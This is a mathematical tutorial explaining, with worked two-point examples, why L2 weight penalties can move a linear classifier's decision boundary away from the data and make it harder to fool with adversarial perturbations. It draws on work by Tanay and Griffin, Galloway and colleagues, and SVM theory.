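# Why a small weight norm makes a linear classifier harder to fool with adversarial perturbations

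## Linear classifiers, margins and adversarial perturbations

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the products and a constant, and checking whether the total is positive or negative. The inputs for which the total is zero form a flat boundary between the classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that pushes it across this boundary, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The problem is best known from deep neural networks, where changes too faint for a person to notice can alter the predicted class of a photograph. Linear classifiers can have the same problem, and they are simple enough to analyse by hand.

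People who train classifiers often add a penalty on large weights, and researchers have reported that linear classifiers with such a penalty are harder to fool. This is puzzling because multiplying all the weights and the constant by 0.1 shrinks every score tenfold without changing its sign. Every prediction therefore stays the same, and so does the distance an adversary has to push each input to change its prediction. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, make the same point about accuracy on new data: all positive multiples of a weight vector define the same boundary, so there is no reason in advance to expect small weights to do better.

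The size of the weights matters during training but not afterwards. Training selects the boundary with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the totals fit the correct answers, and the loss depends on the size of the totals as well as their sign. Keeping the weights small therefore changes which boundary has the lowest loss. The new boundary tends to be further from the data on average, though it can be closer to some points.

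### Scores, margins and distances

Write the input as x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The classifier consists of a weight vector w, also d numbers long, and a single number b, the bias. Its score for the input is

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each input has a true label y, either +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of exactly zero. With two features it is a straight line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane. The weight vector stands at right angles to it.

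Multiplying the score by the label gives the functional margin, y·s(x), which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. According to the lecture notes for CS229, a Stanford machine learning course, a large functional margin represents a confident and correct prediction. The notes also explain that this measure is flawed because doubling w and b doubles the functional margin without changing any predictions.

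The remedy is to divide by the weight norm ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is the signed distance,

y·d(x) = y·s(x)/‖w‖.

This is the straight-line distance from the input to the boundary, with a minus sign if the input lies on the wrong side. Textbooks often call it the geometric margin, but terms are used inconsistently in this literature. For example, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, first describe the raw score as a signed distance and only later separate out the factor ‖w‖.

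For example, a classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has ‖w‖ = 5. Its boundary is a line that crosses the vertical axis at 1.25 and the horizontal axis at about 1.67. The point P = (3, 4), with label +1, has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so its distance from the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The point Q = (1, 1), with label −1, has a score of 2. Because this score is positive, the classifier gets Q wrong, with a functional margin of −2 and a signed distance of −0.4. To flip the prediction for P, an adversary has to move it at least 4 units. The shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary and meets it at (0.6, 0.8). Dividing both w and b by 10 reduces P's score to 2 and the norm to 0.5, so the distance is still 4.

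The CS229 notes have a similar drawing, with one point far from the line and another just barely on the correct side of it. It illustrates how a slight shift of the line would change the prediction for the nearer point. An adversary moves the point instead of the line, but the nearer point is still the one at risk.

The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that brings an input to the boundary, and its size depends on how we measure it. The Euclidean or L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. Here, "norm" and "distance" are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

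Redrawing a 3 as a 7 moves the image across the boundary, but a classifier that then labels it "7" has made no mistake. Tanay and Griffin call a change adversarial only when the original and altered images are very close together. They consider both the nearest point on the boundary, where the score is zero, and the input's mirror image, which lies the same distance from the boundary on the other side and has a score of equal size and opposite sign. If the boundary is good, a person looking at the mirror image would agree that its class has changed, but if the boundary is bad, a person could not tell the mirror image from the original.

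A training set is linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every training input on its correct side. Infinitely many boundaries then do so, and some pass much closer to the data than others. One measure of closeness is the smallest distance, which is the lowest signed distance in the training set. The maximum-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. Tanay and Griffin instead use the mean signed distance over the training set, which they call the adversarial distance. A boundary can have a high mean distance and still pass very close to a few points, so people using these two measures can disagree about the same classifier.

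### Three loss functions and a penalty

A loss function f turns the functional margin z = y·s(x) of one training input into a number, and training tries to make the average of these numbers small:

R(w, b) = (1/n) Σ f(y·s(x)),

where the sum runs over all n training inputs. Three choices of f matter here.

- The 0-1 loss is 1 if z ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise.
- The hinge loss is max(1 − z, 0). Support vector machines (SVMs) use it.
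- The softplus loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Logistic regression uses it, so it also goes by the name of logistic loss.

With the 0-1 loss, R is the share of training inputs that the classifier gets wrong. People often care about this quantity, but it is useless for gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually changes no predictions, so the 0-1 loss has no slope to follow, while the hinge and softplus losses do. These two losses also stay above zero for some inputs that the classifier gets right. The hinge loss is positive until the functional margin reaches 1, and the softplus loss is positive at every margin, though it quickly becomes tiny as the margin grows.

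The 0-1 loss ignores the size of the weights. The other two don't, as the points P and Q from the graph paper show when the weights and bias shrink together:

| Weight norm | Margin of P | Hinge, P | Softplus, P | Margin of Q | Hinge, Q | Softplus, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.000 | −2 | 3 | 2.127 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.127 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.798 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.598 | −0.02 | 1.02 | 0.703 |

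The line on the paper is the same in all three rows. In the top row, P adds almost nothing to the loss, so a training algorithm could move the line much closer to P with almost no increase in P's loss if that lowered Q's loss. In the bottom row, the two points have similar losses, and moving the line towards P increases the loss by about as much as moving it towards Q reduces it.

To keep the weights small, one adds a term to the average loss. In the web version of *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, the full quantity to minimise is

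L(w, b) = R(w, b) + λ‖w‖².

The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger λ gives smaller weights. Researchers call this technique L2 regularization. They also call it weight decay, because in gradient descent it shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without the penalty, the weights can grow indefinitely. If the boundary already has every training input on the correct side, multiplying w and b by any factor greater than one lowers the softplus loss on every input.

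### Why λ values from different papers don't compare

Authors write the penalty in several ways, so the same coefficient can give a strong penalty in one paper and a negligible one in another.

SVM texts usually put the constant on the loss instead of the penalty. The CS229 notes minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, where the slack ξ is the amount by which an input's functional margin falls short of 1. At the solution, the slack equals the hinge loss, so a large C means a weak penalty. *Support Vector Machines*, a page in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, has the same formula and describes C as an inverse regularization parameter. Dividing the formula by C and by the number of inputs n gives an average loss plus a penalty with λ = 1/(2Cn). The relation is often shortened to C = 1/λ, but that holds only if the two formulas otherwise match, and here they differ in the factor of ½ and the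 averaging over n. For 6,000 training images, C = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.00008.

The n appears because one formula sums the losses and the other averages them. *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs*, from scikit-learn, notes that a summed loss grows with every extra training sample while the penalty stays the same. Using the same C on a larger training set therefore weakens the penalty in effect.

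Galloway and colleagues penalise the plain norm, λ‖w‖, whereas Tanay and Griffin penalise its square. A coefficient of λ on the plain norm shrinks the weights as strongly as a coefficient of λ/(2‖w‖) on the squared norm, so the conversion between the two depends on the learned weights.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, weights 255 times smaller produce the same scores, and λ has to be about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect on the squared norm. Tanay and Griffin vary λ from 0.1 to 10 million, and Galloway and colleagues use values such as 0.05 and 3.25, but these values alone don't show that Tanay and Griffin tried far stronger penalties. Trends within one experiment are informative, but raw values of λ mostly can't be compared across experiments.

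### MNIST and the 3-versus-7 task

Much of the experimental work uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A linear classifier on MNIST has one weight per pixel, so one can display the weights as an image to see what the classifier responds to.

A basic linear classifier separates two classes and MNIST has ten digits, so researchers train it on pairs of digits. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair, with 3,000 training images per digit. They found that whether strong adversarial examples appear depends on how hard the two digits are to tell apart. For example, 7s and 9s are harder to tell apart than 0s and 1s.

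The digits 3 and 7 are the pair with the longest history in this debate. Goodfellow and colleagues used them in 2015 to argue that linearity makes classifiers vulnerable, because many tiny changes, one per pixel, can add up to a large change in the score. They trained a logistic regression model that misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered test images. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, in whichever direction moved the score toward the wrong digit, raised the error rate to 99%.

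Galloway and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the same task with a strong L2 penalty. It got 64% of the test images wrong under the same attack and about 4% wrong without any attack. That is a large improvement under attack, with a noticeable loss of accuracy on clean images, but a classifier that fails on 64% of attacked images is still far from safe. The comparison with the earlier group's 99% is also loose, because that figure comes from a different training run and the penalty may not be the only difference. Galloway and colleagues warn that an error rate at a single attack size isn't very informative.

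Still, the result bears on what causes adversarial examples. If linearity caused them, replacing one linear boundary with another shouldn't help much. Tanay and Griffin had already argued against that explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016), writing that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples, which arise when the boundary lies close to the data. On that view, a weight penalty can help, provided it moves the boundary away from the data.

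### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a small weight norm makes a linear classifier harder to fool. Geometry gives exact distances to the boundary of any linear classifier, but it doesn't determine which boundary training will find. Limit analysis does, for weights close to zero, though it doesn't show how near a practical classifier gets to that limit. Worst-case theorems prove that certain penalties are equivalent to training against an adversary with a fixed budget, but this guarantee covers only the training set. Statistical models extend to new inputs by assuming how the data are distributed. Experiments on digits, spam and malware avoid that assumption, but each covers only particular data, attacks and a limited range of λ.

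## How the weight norm sets the distance to the boundary

### The shortest path to the boundary

When an adversary adds a perturbation r to an input x, the new score is

s(x + r) = w·(x + r) + b = s(x) + w·r.

The score changes by w·r, whatever the input was. To reach the boundary, where the score is zero, the adversary needs w·r = −s(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given length can do:

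|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖r‖,

with equality only when r points along w or directly against it. It follows that r must be at least |s(x)|/‖w‖ long. To find the perturbation that is exactly this long, set r = cw for some number c. The condition becomes c‖w‖² = −s(x), which gives

r = −s(x)w/‖w‖².

The same formula appears as a lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026).

The earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, gives the point P = (3, 4), labeled +1, a score of 20. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the minimal perturbation is −20 × (3, 4)/25 = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. Any other direction requires a longer perturbation. Moving P straight down lowers the score by 4 per unit, so it reaches the boundary after 5 units. Moving it left lowers the score by 3 per unit, so it reaches the boundary after about 6.67 units. Moving it directly against w lowers the score by 5 per unit,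 which is the weight norm. The norm is the fastest rate at which the score can change per unit moved, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the norm.

The result does not depend on P having the same coordinates as w. The point Q = (1, 1) has a score of 2, so its minimal perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which points in the same direction as P's and is a tenth as long. An adversary therefore needs only one direction to attack a linear classifier, and reverses it for points on the other side of the boundary.

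*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the minimal perturbation of a general classifier, such as a neural network, has no closed formula. Attack algorithms search for it step by step, and the distance they return may be longer than the true minimum. One such algorithm, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input, applies the formula above, and repeats until the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, the first step gives the exact minimal perturbation.

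### Projected and mirror images

Adding the minimal perturbation to x gives the projected image on the boundary,

x_p = x − s(x)w/‖w‖²,

and adding it twice gives the mirror image on the far side,

x_m = x − 2s(x)w/‖w‖².

For P, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.8, −2.4), with scores of 0 and −20.

Tanay and Griffin describe the projected image as a low-confidence adversarial example and the mirror image as a high-confidence one. In logistic regression, the probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 50% on the boundary. At the mirror image, the wrong class has the same probability that the right class had at x.

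The projected image lies on the boundary, where the score is zero, so its predicted class depends on how the software breaks the tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by making the final perturbation 2% longer. For P, that means moving 4.08 units instead of 4, which brings the score to −0.4.

### Why shrinking the weights does nothing by itself

A smaller norm increases the distance |s(x)|/‖w‖ only if the score shrinks proportionally less. Multiplying both w and b by 0.1 shrinks the score and the norm equally, so P stays 4 units from the boundary. Its minimal perturbation is also unchanged, at −2 × (0.3, 0.4)/0.25 = (−2.4, −3.2).

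The smaller weights do make the model less confident. Logistic regression now puts the probability that P belongs to class +1 at 88%, down from above 99.9999% with the original weights. Moving P by one unit also changes its score by at most 0.5 instead of 5. But P is no safer, because its score has also shrunk tenfold, from 20 to 2.

Shrinking w while leaving b at −5 shifts the boundary parallel to itself, and its distance from the origin, |b|/‖w‖, rises from 1 to 10. P is only 5 units from the origin, so the boundary now lies beyond it. P's score becomes −2.5, and the classifier gets it wrong.

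With more than two classes, the norms of the individual weight vectors are even less informative. Each class has its own weight vector and score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the individual norms without moving any boundary.

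### When a smaller norm does mean a larger distance

The norm becomes informative once something fixes the size of the scores. Suppose every training input has a functional margin of at least 1, so that y·s(x) ≥ 1. Dividing both sides by the norm gives

y·d(x) ≥ 1/‖w‖.

Every training input is then at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, on the correct side. A norm of 0.5 guarantees a distance of 2, and a norm of 0.1 guarantees a distance of 10.

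This leads to a way of finding the boundary with the largest smallest distance. Lecture notes from UMass get there by a change of variables. Start by looking for the weights that maximise γ/‖w‖, where γ is a positive number that no functional margin may fall below. Now divide the weights (and the bias, if there is one) by γ. The boundary stays put, the lowest margin allowed becomes 1, and γ disappears from the problem. What remains is to maximise 1 divided by the norm of the new weights, which is the same as

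minimising ‖w‖ subject to y·s(x) ≥ 1 for every training input.

This is the hard-margin SVM, called "hard" because no training input may break the constraint. At the solution, the nearest inputs have a functional margin of exactly 1 and lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. One could also fix the norm at 1, as *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2019) suggests, and then maximise the lowest functional margin. This gives the same boundary, but every classifier then has the same weight norm.

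The points P and Q make a small training set, with labels +1 and −1. A vertical line halfway between them has w = (1, 0) and b = −2. Both functional margins are 1 and the norm of w is 1, so each point is 1 unit from the line. The perpendicular bisector of the segment from Q to P has w ≈ (0.31, 0.46) and b ≈ −1.77. Both functional margins are again 1, but the norm is only 0.55, so each point is 1.80 units from the line. No line between the points can be farther than this from both, because 1.80 units is half the distance between them, which is about 3.61 units.

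Without the constraint, comparing norms is misleading. The shrunken classifier with w = (0.3, 0.4) and b = −0.5 has a norm of 0.5, which is lower than the bisector's, yet it puts Q on the wrong side. Conversely, writing the vertical line as w = (10, 0) and b = −20 gives a norm of 10, which guarantees a distance of only 0.1, although both points are still 1 unit away.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, show that the minimum-norm boundary is unique and that the nearest training inputs, the support vectors, are enough to determine it. They aimed for accuracy on new data and did not consider adversaries. If the boundary separates the training set, the expected error rate on new inputs is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training inputs.

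In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use an older result from robust optimization to make the link to adversaries explicit. They define a maximally robust classifier as one that classifies every training input correctly under all perturbations up to size ε, for the largest possible ε. For linear classifiers and separable data, the maximally robust, maximum-margin and minimum-norm problems are equivalent. This is because the worst perturbation of Euclidean size ε lowers every functional margin by ε‖w‖, so every input stays correctly classified as long as the lowest margin is greater than ε‖w‖. With the lowest margin fixed at 1, a smaller norm allows a larger ε.

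This is the clearest sense in which a small norm makes a linear classifier harder to fool, but it concerns only the training inputs nearest to the boundary, so the average distance could be larger for another classifier. It also requires separable data, because otherwise no weights satisfy the constraint. Cortes and Vapnik's "soft margin" allows some inputs to violate the constraint but penalizes the violations. Ordinary training with a weight penalty also allows violations. If the weight penalty is strong enough to push functional margins below 1, the norm keeps falling, but 1/‖w‖ is no longer a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary.

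### Other ways to measure the perturbation

The same reasoning works for other norms, with the dual norm measuring the weights. Faghri and colleagues define the dual norm of w as the largest value of |w·r| over all perturbations r of size 1 or less, which is the fastest the score can change per unit of perturbation size. The distance to the boundary is therefore |s(x)| divided by the dual norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) gives a signed version of this distance for boundaries through the origin, with the functional margin in place of |s(x)|.

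For the Lp norms, Hölder's inequality identifies the dual norm:

|w·r| ≤ ‖r‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the case p = q = 2. When p is infinite, q is 1, and when p is 1, q is infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the resulting distance as |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gave an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm long before research on adversarial examples in neural networks began.

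For P, whose score is 20, the three most common norms give these results:

| Size of perturbation | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Distance | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: 5 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| L∞ | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 5 | (0, −5) |

Under L∞, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount, so the effects of all the weights add up. Under L1, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others, so the adversary does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight.

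These formulas assume that features can take any value, but pixels have a limited range, and Scionis and colleagues require the perturbed input to stay within it. If the features in the example could not be negative, the L1 perturbation of P would be invalid because it ends at (3, −1). The adversary would have to lower the second feature to 0 and then the first by 1.33, for a total of 5.33 instead of 5. With such limits, the formula gives a lower bound on the true distance.

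The hard-margin argument also carries over. With every functional margin at 1 or more, the boundary with the largest smallest distance is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Which boundary that is depends on how we measure the perturbation. Here are four lines that separate P and Q, each scaled so that both functional margins are 1:

| Weights | L2 distance | L∞ distance | L1 distance |
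|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), vertical line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0.67), horizontal line | 1.50 | **1.50** | 1.50 |
| (0.31, 0.46), perpendicular bisector | **1.80** | 1.30 | 2.17 |
| (0.40, 0.40), equal weights | 1.77 | 1.25 | **2.50** |

The bold figures are the largest distances any line can achieve in each column. The perpendicular bisector is best under L2, but the horizontal line is better against an L∞ adversary, even though its Euclidean norm is larger. The advice to keep weights small is therefore incomplete without knowing what the adversary can do. Someone editing spam or malware, for example, faces different limits from someone altering the pixels of an image.

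### Why the sign perturbation is exact for linear models

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, the best-known attack under L∞. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts each feature by ε in that direction.

For a neural network this is an approximation, because the gradient can change as the input moves. For logistic regression it is exact. The gradient of the softplus loss with respect to x is −y·w multiplied by a positive number. That number depends on the score but doesn't affect any signs, so the perturbation is

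r = −ε·y·sign(w).

Shifting each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the functional margin reduces it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁. By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation with an L∞ size of ε or less can lower it further. The softplus loss rises as the margin falls, so this perturbation also raises the loss the most. For P with ε = 1, the perturbation is (−1, −1) and the score drops from 20 to 13. The score reaches zero at ε = 20/7.

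The perturbation depends only on the input's label and the signs of the weights. On the 3-versus-7 task, the attack therefore adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits. Their argument that inputs with many features are easier to attack starts from the fact that the sum ‖w‖₁ has one term per feature.

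Galloway and colleagues point out that the worst-case perturbation under L∞ differs from the worst case under L2. They produced nearly the same error rate with less distortion by moving along the gradient itself, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, instead of along its sign. The sign method shifts every pixel by the same amount, so it adds Euclidean distance even where a tiny weight means the shift has almost no effect. A sign perturbation that just reaches the boundary has a Euclidean length of √d·|s(x)|/‖w‖₁, where d is the number of features. For P, that is 4.04, close to the minimum of 4 because the two weights are similar. With 784 pixels and very unequal weights, the sign perturbation could be up to 28 times as long as the minimum.

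### From measuring distances to choosing a boundary

Once the weights are known, finding the distance takes a single division, but choosing the weights is harder. Mangasarian looked for the plane that minimises the total distance of misclassified points from it. For L1 distance, this plane can be found by solving two linear programs per feature, which is computationally feasible. For the other Lp norms, including L2 and L∞, a related decision problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The hinge and softplus losses are easier to minimise but can give a different boundary.

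Even with the loss and the data fixed, the boundary can depend on the training algorithm. Faghri and colleagues show that, on separable data with an exponential loss and no weight penalty, gradient descent approaches the maximally robust boundary for L2 perturbations. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, approaches the one for L∞. Sign gradient descent, which changes all the weights by equal amounts, approaches the one for L1. The theorem leaves out the bias, but centring the data first can address this.

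Centring P and Q moves them to (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). If the weights start at zero, the loss always falls fastest along (1, 1.5). Gradient descent follows this direction and arrives at the perpendicular bisector. Coordinate descent changes only the second weight, which gives the horizontal line, and sign gradient descent changes both weights equally, which gives the line with equal weights. These are the three winners from the table. Each algorithm reaches a boundary that a minimum-norm problem would select, even though the norm of its own weights grows without limit as training continues.

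## What small weights do to the hinge and softplus losses

Each functional margin in the loss is a signed distance multiplied by the weight norm, and Tanay and Griffin base their explanation of weight penalties on this product. Substituting it into the average loss gives

R(w, b) = (1/n) Σ f(‖w‖ · y·d(x)).

Changing the norm stretches or compresses the loss curve but leaves the distances unchanged. Tanay and Griffin write this scaled loss as f_‖w‖(z) = f(‖w‖z). Its shape determines which training points most influence the boundary.

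### The loss as a function of distance

The scaled hinge loss is max(1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x), 0). It falls linearly until the signed distance y·d(x) reaches 1/‖w‖, then stays at zero. With a norm of 10, a point on the correct side adds nothing to the loss once it is more than 0.1 units from the boundary. If the norm is 0.1, correctly classified points add to the loss until they are 10 units away. The softplus loss stretches in the same way but has no corner, while the 0-1 loss is the same at every norm.

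Suppose a boundary lies at signed distances of 3, 1 and −0.5 from three training points, so that the classifier gets the third one wrong. The losses are:

| Weight norm | Loss | Distance 3 | Distance 1 | Distance −0.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hinge | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.000 |
| 10 | Softplus | 0.000 | 0.000 | 5.007 | 1.669 |
| 1 | Hinge | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Softplus | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.974 | 0.445 |
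| 0.1 | Hinge | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.883 |
| 0.1 | Softplus | 0.554 | 0.644 | 0.718 | 0.639 |

The mean 0-1 loss is 1/3 throughout.

The position of the boundary depends on how much each point's loss changes when the boundary moves, which is the slope of the loss curve at that point. For the softplus loss, the slope is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the functional margin. At a norm of 10, the misclassified point accounts for more than 99.99% of the total slope. At a norm of 1, the shares are 66% for the misclassified point, 29% for the point at distance 1 and 5% for the point at distance 3. At a norm of 0.1, they are 36%, 34% and 30%, so the three points have nearly equal influence.

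### Large norms and the error distance

To see what happens as the norm grows, take the norm out of the hinge loss as a factor:

max(1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x), 0) = ‖w‖ · max(1/‖w‖ − y·d(x), 0).

As ‖w‖ grows, 1/‖w‖ shrinks towards zero and the hinge loss approaches ‖w‖ · max(−y·d(x), 0). The softplus loss approaches the same expression. For a misclassified point, e^(−‖w‖·y·d(x)) becomes so large that the 1 added to it in the logarithm hardly matters, and the loss is close to −‖w‖·y·d(x). For a correctly classified point, the exponential goes to zero and the loss goes to ln 1 = 0.

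Both losses therefore penalise only the misclassified points, in proportion to how far they are on the wrong side. Averaging over the training set gives

R(w, b) ≈ ‖w‖ · d_err, where d_err = (1/n) Σ (−y·d(x)),

with the sum running over the misclassified points only. Tanay and Griffin call d_err the error distance. In the example it is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167, so the formula predicts a mean loss of 1.667 at a norm of 10. The softplus mean of 1.669 is very close. The hinge mean of 2.000 is further off because the hinge loss adds an extra 1 for every misclassified point, whatever the norm. At a norm of 1,000, that extra is negligible, and the hinge mean is 167.0 against a prediction of 166.7.

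Tanay and Griffin say that minimising the error distance is similar to minimising the error rate, but they note that if every training point lay exactly on the boundary, the error distance would be zero and the error rate, by their definition, would be 100%. The two measures can also disagree in less extreme cases. Suppose one boundary misclassifies one point out of 100, by 5 units, and another misclassifies four points by 1 unit each. The second has the smaller error distance, 0.04 against 0.05, but four times as many errors.

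If any point is on the wrong side of the boundary, ‖w‖·d_err grows with the norm, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the weights even without a weight penalty. In the example, a norm of 10 gives a mean softplus loss of 1.669, but setting all the weights and the bias to zero gives ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the boundary is fixed and only the norm varies, the softplus loss is lowest at a norm of about 1.2.

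When the classes overlap, so that no boundary classifies every point correctly, the learned norm stays finite even under a weak penalty. The softplus loss is never below ‖w‖·d_err, and the loss after training is at most ln 2, so the norm is at most ln 2/d_err. For the hinge loss, the limit is 1/d_err. Misclassified points have more influence under a weak penalty than under a strong one, but correctly classified points near the boundary still have some.

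On separable data the norm can grow indefinitely, but then the error distance is zero for every separating boundary, so which boundary is best depends on the small losses that the approximation leaves out. For a correctly classified point far from the corner of the curve, the softplus loss is about e^(−‖w‖·y·d(x)). At a norm of 10, a point at distance 1 contributes about 0.00005, which is hundreds of millions of times more than a point at distance 3. The nearest points therefore contribute most of the loss, and as the penalty goes to zero the boundary approaches the maximum-margin one. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof of this for a broad class of losses. Its calculations for logistic regression show that the approach is very slow as λ falls.

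### Small norms and the adversarial distance

When the norm is small enough, every functional margin is below 1 and the whole training set lies on the sloping part of the hinge curve. The hinge loss of each point is then 1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x). The softplus curve has a height of ln 2 and a slope of −1/2 at zero, so close to zero it is approximately ln 2 − ½‖w‖·y·d(x). Tanay and Griffin write both results as

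f(‖w‖·y·d(x)) ≈ α − β‖w‖·y·d(x),

with α = β = 1 for the hinge loss, and α = ln 2 and β = ½ for the softplus loss. Averaging over the training set gives

R(w, b) ≈ α − β‖w‖·d_adv, where d_adv = (1/n) Σ y·d(x).

The sum now includes every training point, and d_adv is the adversarial distance. For a given norm, the boundary with the highest adversarial distance has the lowest loss. In the example, d_adv is (3 + 1 − 0.5)/3 ≈ 1.167.

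When the weights are small, moving the boundary away from correctly classified points lowers the loss, even though the number of errors stays the same. This is the core of Tanay and Griffin's argument that small weights make a classifier harder to fool.

How much this protects any particular input is less clear. A linear loss falls just as much when a point's signed distance from the boundary rises from 3 to 4 as when it rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The first change adds distance to an input that was already hard to attack, while the second corrects a mistake. The average distance can therefore be high even when the smallest is very low. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) addresses the trade-off between the average and smallest distances, and adds a term to the training loss that directly increases the average margin. With the hinge or logistic loss, the resulting classifier still approaches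 the most accurate possible one as the sample grows.

### How accurate the straight-line formula is

For the hinge loss, the formula is exact as long as ‖w‖·y·d(x) is at most 1 for every training point. Misclassified points always meet this condition because their functional margins are negative. In the example, the furthest correctly classified point is 3 units from the boundary, so the formula is exact for any norm up to 1/3. At a norm of 0.1, it gives 1 − 0.1 × 1.167 = 0.883, the value in the table.

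*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses this condition in a proof about adversarial training. The proof fixes the weight norm at 1, assumes that every input has norm at most 1, and replaces the hinge loss with its linear part. But it also draws the features from normal distributions, which are unbounded, so the replacement can only be approximate in that model.

For the softplus loss, the formula is never exact except at a margin of zero. The next term in the expansion is z²/8, where z is the functional margin:

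ln(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8.

The straight line always lies below the curve, and the gap is never more than z²/8. At a norm of 0.1, the three margins are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05. The straight-line formula gives a mean loss of 0.635, and the true mean is 0.639. Almost all of this difference comes from the z²/8 term, which averages 0.0043. Keeping every margin between −0.28 and 0.28 is enough to keep the error below 0.01 for every point. At a norm of 1, the formula is too inaccurate to use, since it predicts a mean loss of 0.110 and the true mean is 0.445.

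The z²/8 term grows with distance on both sides of the boundary, so it adds to the loss of any boundary that leaves the points widely spread around it. As the penalty weakens, this term is the first to move a logistic regression away from the boundary with the greatest adversarial distance.

### Training chooses the norm as well as the boundary

So far the norm has been a fixed number, but in practice one sets λ and training finds the norm. This leaves a gap in the argument. The term −β‖w‖·d_adv becomes lower when either factor grows, so training might achieve a low loss with large weights instead of a large adversarial distance. To rule this out, include the penalty and minimise

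α − β‖w‖·d_adv + λ‖w‖².

For a given boundary, d_adv is fixed and this is a quadratic in the norm. Setting its derivative, −β·d_adv + 2λ‖w‖, to zero gives

‖w‖ = β·d_adv/(2λ),

provided d_adv is positive. Putting this norm back into the formula gives the lowest penalised loss that the boundary can reach:

α − β²·d_adv²/(4λ).

Under the straight-line approximation, the boundary with the greatest adversarial distance has the lowest value for every λ. A larger λ shrinks the weights, which makes the approximation more accurate. When λ is large enough for the approximation to work, the best boundary is therefore the one with the greatest adversarial distance.

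For the example boundary and the hinge loss, λ ≈ 5.83 gives a norm of 0.1 and a penalised loss of 0.942. Another boundary with an adversarial distance of 1 would have a smaller norm, 0.086, but a higher penalised loss, 0.957, so training picks the first boundary despite its larger weights. At a fixed λ, a smaller norm is a sign of a smaller adversarial distance, contrary to what the advice to keep weights small might suggest.

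Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a precise version of this for classifiers without a bias. They studied what happens to training when some labels are wrong, not adversarial perturbations. Their "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is the hinge loss without its flat part, so it can go below zero. In the notation used here, their solution is

w = (1/(2λ)) · (1/n) Σ y·x.

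The weight vector points in the same direction as the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and changing λ changes only its length. With equal numbers of inputs in each class, it points from one class mean to the other, as in the nearest-centroid classifier.

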